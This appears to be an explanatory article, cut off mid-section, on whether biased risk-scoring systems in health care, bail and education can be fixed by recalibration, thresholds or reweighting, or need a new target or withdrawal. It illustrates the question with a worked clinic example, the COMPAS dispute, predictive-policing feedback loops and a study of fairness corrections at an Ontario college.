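# Technical recalibration versus ethical redesign of biased algorithmic systems

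## What it means to recalibrate, redesign or withdraw a system

Banks, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail, who receives extra care and whose benefit claim is investigated. A model is trained on records of past cases and gives each new person a risk score, which staff read as the chance of some outcome. The organisation then acts on the people who score high. When the scores, or the decisions based on them, are systematically wrong for some groups, the problem is usually called algorithmic bias. Fazelpour and Danks (2021) define the term neutrally in *Algorithmic bias* as systematic deviation from a norm. The norm may be statistical, legal or moral, so a model can be biased by one standard but not by another.

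The owner of a biased system can recalibrate it by correcting the model's outputs, redesign it by changing what the model predicts or what happens to the people it selects, or withdraw it from use. Most research on fair machine learning focuses on correction. Critics reply that no correction can remove a bias in the model's objective, and that the owner should then, on ethical grounds, redesign or withdraw the system. Judging that argument requires knowing where bias can occur in a system and which remedies can address it in each place.

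### How a clinic builds a score

A hypothetical clinic has 2,000 patients and an extra-care programme with 600 places. A nurse phones each patient in the programme every week and arranges quick appointments. The clinic wants to use a model to choose which patients get a place.

A clinic first has to decide what its system is for. It might want to keep its sickest patients from getting worse or to cut its hospital bills, and these aims would select different patients. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) put this choice before any measurement, because someone who rejects the goal will not accept a model that serves it well, whatever its fairness statistics. Organisations often skip this step. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that administrators rarely state their values before they choose a policy,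 whereas a model needs an objective in advance. Engineers may then have to choose the objective, and they may pick whatever is technically convenient.

Suppose the clinic decides to help the sick. It needs a target, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, but its database doesn't record need. The clinic could use next year's medical spending as a proxy, a target that stands in for what it cares about because it is easier to record. Sick people tend to have higher medical bills, but patients who lack insurance or transport, or whose doctors offer them less treatment, have smaller bills at the same level of illness. If those obstacles affect one group more than another, the target has label bias, meaning that its error differs between groups. At the same level of spending, patients in the more affected group will tend to be sicker.

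*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, describes cost-predicting algorithms in American health care that ranked Black patients below equally sick white ones. It distinguishes the "ideal target", what an algorithm should predict, from the "actual target", what it does predict, and finds that the two differ in many other tools. Emergency triage scores count the resources a nurse expects a patient to use, which vary with race and insurance as well as with urgency. A scheduling model that predicts missed appointments does not distinguish patients who could not get to the clinic from those who chose not to come.

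Training data can also cause problems. If few past patients came from one group, the model will estimate that group's outcomes poorly. Pulse oximeters, which read blood oxygen through the skin, perform worse on Black patients, and Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to development on mostly white patients. The device measures the right quantity, but inaccurately. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use two imaginary engineers to show why it matters whether a model has too little data or biased labels. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. The other has a hiring model that rates women low. He also collects more records of women, but the model doesn't improve, because it learns from human assessors' ratings and the new ratings have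 the same bias.

Accurate records can also lead to biased models. A lender may record incomes correctly even though past discrimination has lowered some of them, and a model trained on those records will carry the effect forward. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias and treat it as a problem with the state of the world, which better measurement cannot fix.

The clinic fits the score to its records. Ideally, the score of a patient with characteristics x is P(Y=1 | X=x), the share of all such patients in whom the target occurs. A single model of diabetic complications may suit no group well, because levels of haemoglobin A1c, a blood measure that doctors use to monitor diabetes, differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes. Deleting race or sex from the inputs is a common but weak precaution. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook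 *Fairness and Machine Learning*, explains that many features that are each slightly correlated with group membership will together reveal it.

The next step is to set the threshold, the score above which the clinic enrols a patient. Sometimes the number of places determines it. Otherwise it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In an extra-care programme, giving a place to a patient who doesn't need it deprives someone else. In emergency triage, a needless quick assessment does little harm compared with a missed emergency, so Obermeyer and colleagues would judge a triage tool chiefly by how many critical cases it misses.

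A score affects people only when somebody acts on it. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) places the unfairness in the rule for using an estimate, not in the estimate itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives an example that supports this, in which a tool wrongly flags more Black prisoners than white ones as likely to reoffend. That seems unfair to the Black prisoners if being flagged means staying in prison, but not if it means access to helpful services. Mitchell and colleagues add that fairness measures can show that an organisation distributes its actions evenly, but not that any of those actions is acceptable.

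Finally, outcomes depend on how the institution uses the scores. Staff may override them or come to rely on them. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, lists the drift from assisting decisions to making them as a typical source of bias in use. Narayanan cites research on Kentucky, where the introduction of risk scores in bail hearings benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail practice more than judges in racially mixed urban areas.

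Sometimes the bias comes entirely from the institution. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes alphabetically by surname. Because hiring ran late, classes at the end of the alphabet had no teachers, and pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks after everyone else. The sorting would have harmed nobody if the teachers had been in place, and cleaning the data could not have prevented the delay.

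### Calibration and error rates

Before opening the programme, the clinic tests its model on last year's patients, who fall into two groups of equal size. In this simplified example, the model predicts whether a patient will have a year of high spending and gives only two scores, 0.6 and 0.1. The clinic will enrol everyone who scores 0.6.

| Last year's patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
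| Score 0.6, high spending | 240 | 120 |
| Score 0.6, no high spending | 160 | 80 |
| Score 0.1, high spending | 60 | 80 |
| Score 0.1, no high spending | 540 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group in which the target occurs. It is 30% in group A (300 of 1,000) and 20% in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the target whom the model wrongly flags. It is about 23% in group A (160 of 700) and 10% in group B (80 of 800). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people whom the model flagged wrongly. It is 40% in both groups (160 of 400 in A and 80 of 200 in B). The last two rates have the same numerator but different denominators, and they are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the false positive rate with the number of flagged people as the denominator, which gives the false discovery rate.

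A score is calibrated by group when

P(Y=1 | S=s, G=g) = s

for every score s and every group g, where Y=1 means that the target occurs, S is the score and G the group. In words: among people with the same score, the target occurs as often as the score says, whichever group they belong to. The clinic's model passes exactly. Of the patients who scored 0.6, high spending followed for 240 of 400 in group A and for 120 of 200 in group B, and the patients who scored 0.1 match just as well. Even so, a patient without high spending is more than twice as likely to get a place in group A as in group B, an instance of a general conflict between fairness measures when base rates differ.

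The figures so far describe spending, but suppose nurses examine all 2,000 patients and record who needs extra care. In group A, the patients in need are the high spenders. In group B, where people have more trouble reaching a doctor, need is more common than high spending. There, 140 of the 200 patients who scored 0.6 need extra care, as do 160 of the 800 who scored 0.1. Each group then has 300 patients in need, but the model identifies 240 of them in group A and only 140 in group B. A score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of need in group A and 70% in group B, a difference that no check against spending would have revealed. Obermeyer and colleagues warn against taking reassurance from such checks. Good performance on the actual target, here spending, shows only that the model predicts that target well. Label bias can be detected only by stating the ideal target, here need, and testing the scores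 against it.

### The responses, from shallow to deep

The clinic can respond in six ways. Each goes further than the one before it in what it changes.

1. Recalibrate the scores. The clinic adjusts them after training so that they match the recorded target again. Platt scaling, a common method, takes the old score as its only input and fits a small regression of the target on it, group by group if necessary. Here the scores already match the bills, so the regression would hand them back unchanged.
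2. Move the thresholds. The scores stay and the bar shifts, perhaps to a different height for each group so as to equalise an error rate. The clinic could hold back some places for group B patients who scored 0.1, though the model could not tell it which of those 800 were the 160 in need.
3. Reweight and retrain. The clinic gives some past cases more weight, or adds a fairness constraint to the training, and fits the model again to the same target.
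4. Change the target. The clinic replaces spending with something nearer to need, such as flare-ups of chronic illness. Obermeyer and colleagues try this first when they find label bias, and leave the rest of the pipeline alone.
5. Change the action, or the process around it. Nurses could visit patients who do not answer the phone, and doctors could refer patients whom the model passed over. The clinic could also spend its modelling budget on more places. Narayanan points to work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, wider access does more for welfare than finer prediction.
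6. Withdraw the model. The clinic suspends it, abandons it, or decides not to build it. The playbook keeps this for cases in which neither a better label nor new data can mend the tool. *Classification* reaches a similar place from the theory: where people cannot agree on an adequate target, suspending the use of machine learning may be right.

Strictly, "recalibration" refers only to the first item, but it is also used loosely for the first three, because all of them leave the system's target and use unchanged. "Technical correction" is a clearer name for those three, and "redesign" covers the fourth and fifth. Researchers have worked mostly on technical corrections. The remedies that Suresh and Guttag found in the literature were mainly reweighting, constraints on the model and separate thresholds, and Black et al. (2023) observe that fixes confined to a few points of the pipeline often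 have little practical effect.

Technical and ethical remedies overlap. Changing a model's target may only require an engineer to point the same code at another column, but it also requires the clinic to decide whom the programme is for. Using spending as the target, in the playbook's words, "values people who get health care more than people who need health care", and replacing it reverses that judgement. Shallower remedies also involve values, since separate thresholds require a view about whose errors do more harm, and recalibration by group requires somebody to choose the groups. Fazelpour and Danks think the difficulty is worse for algorithms than for ordinary politics, because people with different values can often back the same policy, but different values almost always imply different objectives for a model, and so different models. Redesign and correction therefore both involve engineering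 and moral choices, but only a redesign changes the system's target or use.

### Two claims that need separate tests

The case against correction usually treats two claims as one. The first is that technical correction cannot remove a bias that lies in the objective. This is a factual claim, and proofs and experiments bear on it directly. The clinic example makes it plausible, since all three corrections rely on bills. But reserving places for group B would still bring care to some people who need it, so a correction might reduce harm without removing the bias that causes it.

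The other claim is that organisations morally ought to redesign or withdraw some of these systems. This follows from the first claim only if the bias that remains after correction matters enough to justify the change. Withdrawal also requires that no better target is available, since otherwise redesign would be enough, and that whatever replaces the model is no worse. A clinic that stops using a score, for example, goes back to referrals by its doctors, who may favour the patients who turn up and ask. Fazelpour and Danks call the step from bias to a general rejection of algorithms "much too quick", partly because even a biased algorithm can improve on the human practice it replaces.

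The moral claim also does not depend on the factual one. Narayanan imagines a world in which COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, shows no racial disparity, and asks whether its use would be just. Some legal scholars object to any detention for crimes people have not yet committed, so they would want the tool out of bail hearings even if its scores were perfectly calibrated and showed no racial disparity.

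## What can be proved about correcting a model with the wrong target

Whether technical correction can remove a bias in the objective is partly a mathematical question, which a slightly modified clinic example can illustrate. Suppose the model now predicts each patient's spending next year, in dollars. Let Y be the spending the clinic records and Y* the patient's need, measured as what the patient would spend with no obstacles to care. Patients in group A face no obstacles, so Y = Y*. In group B, obstacles reduce spending to 70% of need, so Y = 0.7Y*.

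### Calibrating to spending

For a score in dollars, calibration by group means that average spending at each score equals the score:

E[Y | S=s, G=g] = s

E stands for the average. Average need at the same score then follows by division:

Group A: E[Y* | S=s] = s

Group B: E[Y* | S=s] = s / 0.7 ≈ 1.43s

At a score of $7,000, patients in group A need $7,000 of care on average and patients in group B need $10,000. The scores already match spending, so recalibrating them to spending would again change nothing. Even a model that predicted every bill exactly would leave the same $3,000 gap in need.

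Recalibration can even create the gap. Suppose the two groups are the same size and equally sick, and the model's inputs show how sick a patient is but carry no information about the patient's group. Among patients who need $10,000 of care, those in group A spend $10,000 and those in group B spend $7,000, so the model gives all of them a score of $8,500. The scores underestimate need but rank patients correctly. An auditor who checks calibration by group will find large errors and recommend a correction, which moves these patients' scores to $10,000 in group A and $7,000 in group B. If the clinic enrols everyone above $8,000, the correction excludes these group B patients, who would have qualified without it.

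A model therefore inherits this kind of error only as far as its inputs reveal who belongs to which group. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a formula for a model trained on ratings biased in favour of men. The bias the model inherits is proportional to the rating error multiplied by how much more strongly men's inputs suggest a male applicant than women's inputs do. In experiments with artificially biased labels, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also found that unfairness grew fastest in datasets whose features strongly revealed group membership.

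The constant 0.7 is a simplification, but the result doesn't depend on it. For yes-or-no outcomes, *How to be fair?* (2024) proves that if recording errors depend only on a person's group and true outcome, the probability of the recorded outcome is a linear function of the probability of the true one within each group. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) covers linear regression. If the recording error varies with an input, a model trained on the recorded outcome generally makes errors about the true outcome that vary with that input too, and it predicts the true outcome less accurately than a model trained on the true outcome.

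### Two clinics with identical records

No correction can detect the missing 30% from the records alone, because two clinics with different needs can have identical records. In the first clinic, both groups are equally sick, and obstacles reduce group B's spending by 30%. In the second, there are no obstacles, and patients in group B need 30% less care. Any procedure that uses only the recorded inputs, groups and bills will produce the same scores and enrolment list for both clinics, and a list that is right for one is wrong for the other. This applies to reweighting and separate thresholds as well as recalibration, and collecting more records of the same kind does not help.

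The argument does not rule out correcting a model with a biased objective. If the first clinic's managers knew the figure of 0.7, they could divide group B's scores by it, or lower group B's threshold from $7,000 to $4,900, and both groups would then qualify at the same average need. The code would be trivial, but the managers don't have this figure and would have to get it from outside the records.

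A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. Blum and Stangl's *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) includes a model in which people in group B who truly have the outcome lose their positive label at random, each with the same probability. The recorded positives are then a random sample of the true ones, so the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag, is the same for both. An organisation could equalise this rate between groups using the recorded labels, and it would also be equal for the true outcome, without knowing how many labels are missing. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey of the field, reports Blum and Stangl's finding that under certain such assumptions, fairness constraints also make decisions more accurate.

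The assumption is strong, and it would have failed in last year's test at the clinic. In group B, the model missed 80 of the 200 high spenders, a false negative rate of 40%, and 160 of the 300 patients in need, a rate of 53%. Patients whose need never appeared in the billing records were disproportionately likely to have low scores, as one would expect if the model had learned to associate obstacles to care with low spending.

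### A sample of the true outcome

Suppose nurses assess a random sample of patients from both groups. The clinic can now estimate the average need at each score in each group and replace the old score with that estimate. Group A's scores stay the same, and a group B score of $7,000 becomes $10,000. Equal scores then mean equal average need. So recalibration closes the gap between the groups in this case, provided the clinic recalibrates to need and does so separately for each group.

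However, the correction leaves the order of patients within each group unchanged. For example, one patient in group B has insurance and a car, spends $6,000 and needs $6,000 of care. Another has neither, spends $5,000 and needs $10,000. If their scores match their spending, dividing by 0.7 raises them to about $8,600 and $7,100, and the sicker patient still ranks lower. A model trained on need from the start could have learned how insurance and transport affect spending. The sample at least lets the clinic find out how serious the problem is. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) offers a way to check whether a finished model is valid for its intended outcome. The analyst calibrates the model to each outcome separately before comparing its errors, so that differences in base rates don't distort the comparison.

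The correction also requires the clinic to treat two people with the same original score differently because they belong to different groups. Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that using protected group membership this way may violate the legal doctrine of "no disparate treatment", and they leave the conflict unresolved.

Once the clinic has recalibrated to the nurses' assessments, its score is an estimate of need, and the clinic will judge it by how well it predicts need. The clinic has in effect adopted a new target, so this is a redesign, even though the engineers only fitted a regression to an existing score. Critics of correction can say that the objective had to change, though defenders can reply that changing it took only a sample and an afternoon's work.

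When nobody can observe the true outcome, published knowledge about how the records arise may substitute for a sample. Mikhaeil and colleagues demonstrate this with survey data on diabetes diagnoses. Their model assigns each person an unobserved severity. People above one level have the disease, but they are diagnosed only above a second, higher level, which is higher still for the uninsured, who see doctors less often. The survey data cannot determine the distance between the two levels, so the researchers set it using public health studies of how common diabetes really is. The adjusted predictions were more accurate and more even than predictions from an ordinary regression on diagnoses. When outside knowledge is limited, the researchers recommend varying the unknown quantities and reporting how much the predictions change.

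### Adding predictors

Engineers who face a biased model often reach for more data about each person, on the theory that a useless predictor does no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that with a wrong target this can be false. Let X be the predictors that a model already has, Z a new one, and Ŷ the prediction of the recorded target Y from both. Adding Z changes the average squared error about the true outcome Y* by

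E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y* | X)]

Var is the variance, which measures how uncertain Y remains, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise together. A positive total means that the model got worse. The sum of the first two terms measures how much Z helps to predict the proxy, and it is never negative. Any such help therefore makes the model worse, unless the new predictions also track the true outcome closely enough for the last term to outweigh it. In the simplest case, where the prediction is linear in Z, the engineer should leave Z out if it correlates with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions among people with the same X. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, more predictors help, as is usually advised.

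Among people with the same number of past arrests, living in a heavily policed neighbourhood can predict more future arrests but fewer future offences. Suppose two people have three past arrests each, one from a heavily policed neighbourhood and one from a lightly policed one. The first will probably be arrested again sooner. But it takes fewer offences to collect three arrests in a heavily policed neighbourhood, so the first person has probably offended less in the past and, if neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, will offend less in future. Adding neighbourhood to a model trained to predict arrests therefore improves its predictions of arrests but makes it worse at predicting offences.

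Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then studied 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They had real data on rearrests but had to simulate the offences, which nobody observes. Leaving location out improved the predictions of offending under some assumptions about how location relates to crime and made them worse under others, and it was impossible to tell from the arrest records which assumptions were right.

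The researchers had better evidence in health care, where a synthetic version of real patient records included both spending and illness. They trained two models to predict spending, one with 150 predictors and one with 128 that left out past spending and demographic variables. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Removing the predictors was a technical correction that reduced the harm, although the target was still wrong. It also required judging which predictors reflect illness and which reflect access to care. Where collecting the true outcome for everyone is too expensive, the researchers advise collecting it for a subset of people and using that to choose the predictors.

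### New records that repeat the old error

New data won't reveal the mistake in the clinic's model, because its predictions will still be accurate. Next year's bills will again be 30% lower for group B, and the scores will again pass the calibration check. The problem is worse when the model's decisions determine what gets recorded. If enrolled patients see doctors more often because nurses book appointments for them, their bills will go up, and it will look from the records as if the model chose the right people.

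*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses such a loop using an urn model from probability theory. The urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to past recorded crime. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching area, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.

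Suppose the areas have equal crime rates. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the numbers of balls at the start. If the urn began with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the long-run share of red will average 60%. Now suppose the rates differ, and officers find crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. The share of patrols sent to area B then approaches 100% with probability 1, whereas patrols in proportion to crime would be split about 48% to area A and 52% to area B.

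Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model on data from Oakland, California. Based on estimated drug use, the busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but when the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, that area's share went to 100%. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

The researchers propose correcting the incoming records rather than the prediction software. If an area receives 90% of the patrols, the police discard the records of 90% of the incidents that officers discover there, and if it receives 10% they discard 10%. In simulations, both the urn and PredPol, a commercial policing product, then moved towards the right allocation. This technical correction removes a serious bias without changing the target. It depends on what the researchers call a crucial assumption, that recorded incidents track true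 crime. Suppose two areas have equal crime but officers record every offence in one and only 70% in the other. The filtered urn would settle at about 59% of patrols for the first area and 41% for the second, because the filter corrects for where the police patrol but not for what they choose to record.

### Unequal errors with a perfect target

The best-known impossibility results in this field concern a separate problem, although critics of correction sometimes cite them as if they showed that the objective was wrong. They start from simple arithmetic. Write p for a group's base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people in whom the target occurs, which is 1 minus the false discovery rate. FNR is the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that in any group

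FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Let PPV be 0.6 and FNR 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3:

| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the target | 500 | 300 |
| Have the target and are flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Do not have the target but are flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not have the target | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

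Flags are equally reliable in both groups, and the model finds the same share of real cases in each. Yet people without the target in the first group are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the second. Closing this gap requires letting flags differ in reliability between the groups or letting the model miss a larger share of cases in one group.

This explains much of the dispute over COMPAS. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. It reported that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high rating was about equally reliable for both races, and outside researchers found the scores calibrated. Both sides used the same data, and each was right about its chosen measure.

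In Chouldechova's version of the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again within two years. At ProPublica's cut-off, about 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk were rearrested. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a false negative rate of 0.48 and a false positive rate of 0.23 for white defendants, and the formula gives the same false positive rate. With the Black base rate and the same reliability and false negative rate, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 0.37. The difference in base rates would therefore have produced a large gap on its own. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who were rearrested.

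Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one, while keeping flags equally reliable for both races, would mean failing to flag around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to be rearrested. She thinks it may sometimes be better to give up equal reliability, for instance by setting separate cut-offs for each race. The formula permits this technical correction, but a high rating would then mean different things for Black and white defendants.

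Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a version that covers scores as well as flags. They ask for calibration within each group, for the same average score in both groups among people who have the target, and for the same average score in both groups among people who don't. Call these averages y and x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

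(1−p)x + py = p, or equivalently (1−p)x = p(1−y)

The same x and y can satisfy this for both groups only if the groups have equal base rates or if x = 0 and y = 1, which means that the model predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can be approximately satisfied only if one of these two cases approximately holds. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risk by instinct faces the same conflict.

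Error rates can differ between groups even when the target is the right one. The same arithmetic would apply if courts had a complete record of every offence and one group offended more often. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a case where the data are not in doubt. A forecaster gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and on two in the second, so the forecasts were as good as they could be. But on the days that stayed dry, the forecast chance of rain had been 80% in the first city and only 20% in the second. Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence of a wrong target, and a better target will not necessarily remove them.

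Researchers have looked for ways around the theorem. The survey *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes models that pass some cases to a person. Such a model could keep only a set of cases in which the groups have equal base rates, and satisfy all three conditions there. The theorem still applies to the whole decision process, including the person's decisions.

The two problems interact, because a wrong target can create a difference in base rates. In the clinic's test, 30% of each group needed extra care, but the rates of high spending were 30% and 20%. Arrest records may also miss a lot of reoffending. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the statistics she used. But counting offences instead of arrests might not remove the COMPAS conflict. Fogliato and colleagues added enough undetected white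 reoffenders to make the true reoffending rates equal. For most ways of dividing them between high and low ratings, the racial gaps in error rates became wider than in the arrest data. The undetected offenders would probably have had low scores, so COMPAS would have missed more white offenders than the records suggest.

Northpointe's argument is also fragile. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being caught, COMPAS would fail a standard statistical test of calibration for offending. This is the least favourable placement of the hidden cases, but spreading them more evenly raised the number only to 30. They found the reverse in sentencing data from Pennsylvania, where a tool that seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk could be calibrated for offending if 6.9% of the white reoffenders had escaped arrest. Recalibrating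 that tool to the arrest records would lower white offenders' scores and might introduce a bias where there had been none.

### Calibration for many groups at once

Calibrating by race alone can leave considerable unfairness inside each group. For example, a bank could give every applicant from a poor district the district's average chance of repaying. Its scores would be calibrated for the district but would understate the chances of every creditworthy applicant there. Multicalibration, introduced by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, requires calibration, up to a small error, in every sufficiently large group that a chosen class of simple rules can pick out, such as all combinations of four attributes. The groups can overlap, and nobody has to name them in advance. The learning algorithm repeatedly searches for a group and a score level at which predictions are miscalibrated, then adjusts those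 predictions. It can start from any existing model and need not reduce its accuracy.

These are real gains for a bank whose model has neglected some of its customers. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) adds that multicalibration over a rich enough class of groups guarantees low prediction error, which ordinary calibration does not. But multicalibration still conflicts with equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues choose to strengthen calibration rather than try to equalise errors.

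Multicalibration doesn't repair a wrong target either. The multicalibration paper explicitly addresses bias introduced in learning from the data, not bias in the data themselves. At the clinic, a multicalibrated model of spending would correctly predict the average bills of uninsured women over 60 and of rural men without cars. If the first group spends 0.6 of what it needs and the second 0.5, their scores will reflect only those fractions of their need. A cruder model might have averaged away some of the difference between the two groups.

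With measurements of need in place of bills, multicalibration can adjust the scores of insured and uninsured patients separately. It can therefore move the sicker of two group B patients above the other, which recalibration by group cannot do. Engineers may not always need perfect measurements for this. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) develops methods that estimate and correct multicalibration from weak labels (incomplete or indirect information about the outcome), without a separate set of clean labels. In its simulated test, the estimates converged on the true values as the sample grew, but the experimenters knew how the weak labels had been produced. To use these methods with bills as the weak labels, the clinic would have to know how illness turns into bills for each kind of patient.

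## Tests of fairness corrections on real records

Many organisations did not build the models they use and cannot change them. A college that buys a dropout-warning system gets a score for each student, while the vendor controls the target, the inputs and the training. If the scores are unfair, the college can do little except adjust them or move the threshold. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how much such adjustments achieve, using records from a public college in Ontario, Canada.

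### Six corrections at an Ontario college

The college supplied 168,550 records of students entering their first semester. The researchers could not experiment on the college's commercial warning system, so they trained a replica of the same general type to predict whether a student would complete the programme within the permitted time. They treated the replica as a black box and applied six published corrections to its output, separately for age, gender and residency. All the results come from 42,138 students whose records were not used to train the model or tune the corrections.

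In the paper, a "positive" is a student whom the model predicts will succeed, the reverse of the usual convention for risk scores. The false positive rate is therefore the share of non-finishers whom the model failed to flag (below, "missed"), and 1 minus the true positive rate is the share of finishers whom it flagged (below, "wrongly flagged").

The researchers first recalibrated the scores, separately for domestic and international students. This step changed more decisions than four of the six corrections that followed. The original scores had overstated the risk of dropping out, probably because the researchers had added artificial records of non-finishers to the training data. With more realistic scores and a cut-off of about 50%, the model flagged fewer students. It missed 44% of domestic non-finishers, up from 37%, and 56% of international ones, up from 41%. The recalibrated scores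 matched the records better, but the gap between the two groups in missed non-finishers grew from 4 points to more than 12.

Two of the six corrections did little. The researchers' version of decoupled classifiers works much like Platt scaling applied to each group separately, and it changed 23 predictions for age and none for gender or residency. GetFair looks for the single cut-off that gives the best mix of accuracy and equal flag rates. It narrowed the gap in flag rates between domestic and international students from 16 points to 12 by flagging fewer domestic students, but the model then missed 50% of domestic non-finishers.

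The other four had larger effects on at least one group:

| Correction | Group | Non-finishers missed | Finishers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Under 25 | 43% → 12% | 6% → 37% |
| | Domestic | 44% → 16% | 8% → 37% |
| | International | 56% → 9% | 2% → 50% |
| Modification with bias scores | Women | 56% → 84% | 3% → under 1% |
| | Men | 41% → 73% | 7% → under 1% |
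| Reject option | Domestic | 44% → 38% | 8% → 12% |
| | International | 56% → 58% | 2% → 2% |
| Bias mitigation post-processing | Domestic | 44% → 44% | 8% → 8% |
| | International | 56% → 77% | 2% → 1% |

The researchers' version of group-balanced conformal prediction gives each group its own cut-off so that the model flags the same share of every group, which they set at half. The true positive rate for students under 25 fell from 0.938 to 0.631, so wrong flags rose from 6% to 37%, as the table shows. The model also missed far fewer non-finishers, but only because it flagged so many students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 flagged students in the first weeks of term.

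The choice of a 50% flag rate caused much of this problem. The published rates imply that about 30% of students under 25 did not finish. Even a perfect model would wrongly flag almost a third of the finishers if it had to flag 52% of this age group, as this one did. Before the correction, the model flagged about 18% of all students. Equal flag rates at that level might have worked much better, but the researchers report results only for 50%.

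Modification with bias scores estimates how much a prediction depends on group membership and flips the predictions that look most biased. In the gender test, it was meant to flag female and male finishers at nearly the same rate. It did so by flagging hardly any finishers of either sex, but this also removed most non-finishers from the list. Based on the published rates, about 3,400 of the 4,842 students whose predictions changed were non-finishers whom advisers would no longer contact.

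McConvey and colleagues call this kind of result "fairness theatre": a measure on the college's dashboard improves while the errors that students experience stay the same or get worse. A college that can see and adjust only the outputs may produce fairness theatre in good faith. The term excludes corrections that change almost nothing, because these leave the dashboard as it was.

The last two corrections require the user to specify which group is disadvantaged, and the researchers' versions of both treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. For residency, that group was international students, whom the model already predicted would succeed more often than domestic students (92% against 76%). The reject option flips borderline predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group and against everyone else, and it widened this gap from 16 points to 21. Bias mitigation post-processing estimates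 how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, then replaces the predictions that seem most affected. It changed 706 predictions, all of them for international students, and widened the gap to 20 points.

Both methods favoured the group that already had better predictions. But at this college, advisers do not call students with good predictions. Bias mitigation moved 706 international students off the list, and about 580 of them did not finish. The reject option found more of the domestic students who needed a call. Whether a correction helps a group therefore depends on whether a flag brings useful support or mainly stigma, which the fairness measures do not measure.

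The researchers also tried defining the disadvantaged group as the one with the lowest rate of predicted success. The reject option then narrowed the residency gap to under 9 points, but the model missed 50% of domestic non-finishers instead of 44%. Bias mitigation changed no predictions.

The study covered one college and simulated the restriction on access. Nobody has checked the replica's predictions against those of the vendor's system, and the researchers expect the patterns, but not the exact figures, to recur elsewhere. Some of the failures result from their own choices, including the 50% flag rate and the rule that the smallest group is disadvantaged. The data had no information on race or disability, and only 42 test students were in the "unknown gender" category, too few for reliable estimates. Researchers also cannot learn from old records how advisers and students would respond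 to a corrected list. That requires a live trial, such as the one Amsterdam ran with a reweighted welfare fraud model.

### Evidence in favour of separate thresholds

The correction with the best record in large comparisons was not among the six. It takes the most accurate model available and sets a separate threshold for each group, choosing the thresholds that equalise error rates with the least loss of accuracy. Researchers had long treated this method as a crude baseline and published hundreds of papers that claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, checked those claims by training 11,000 models on six datasets, most of them from US Census Bureau surveys.

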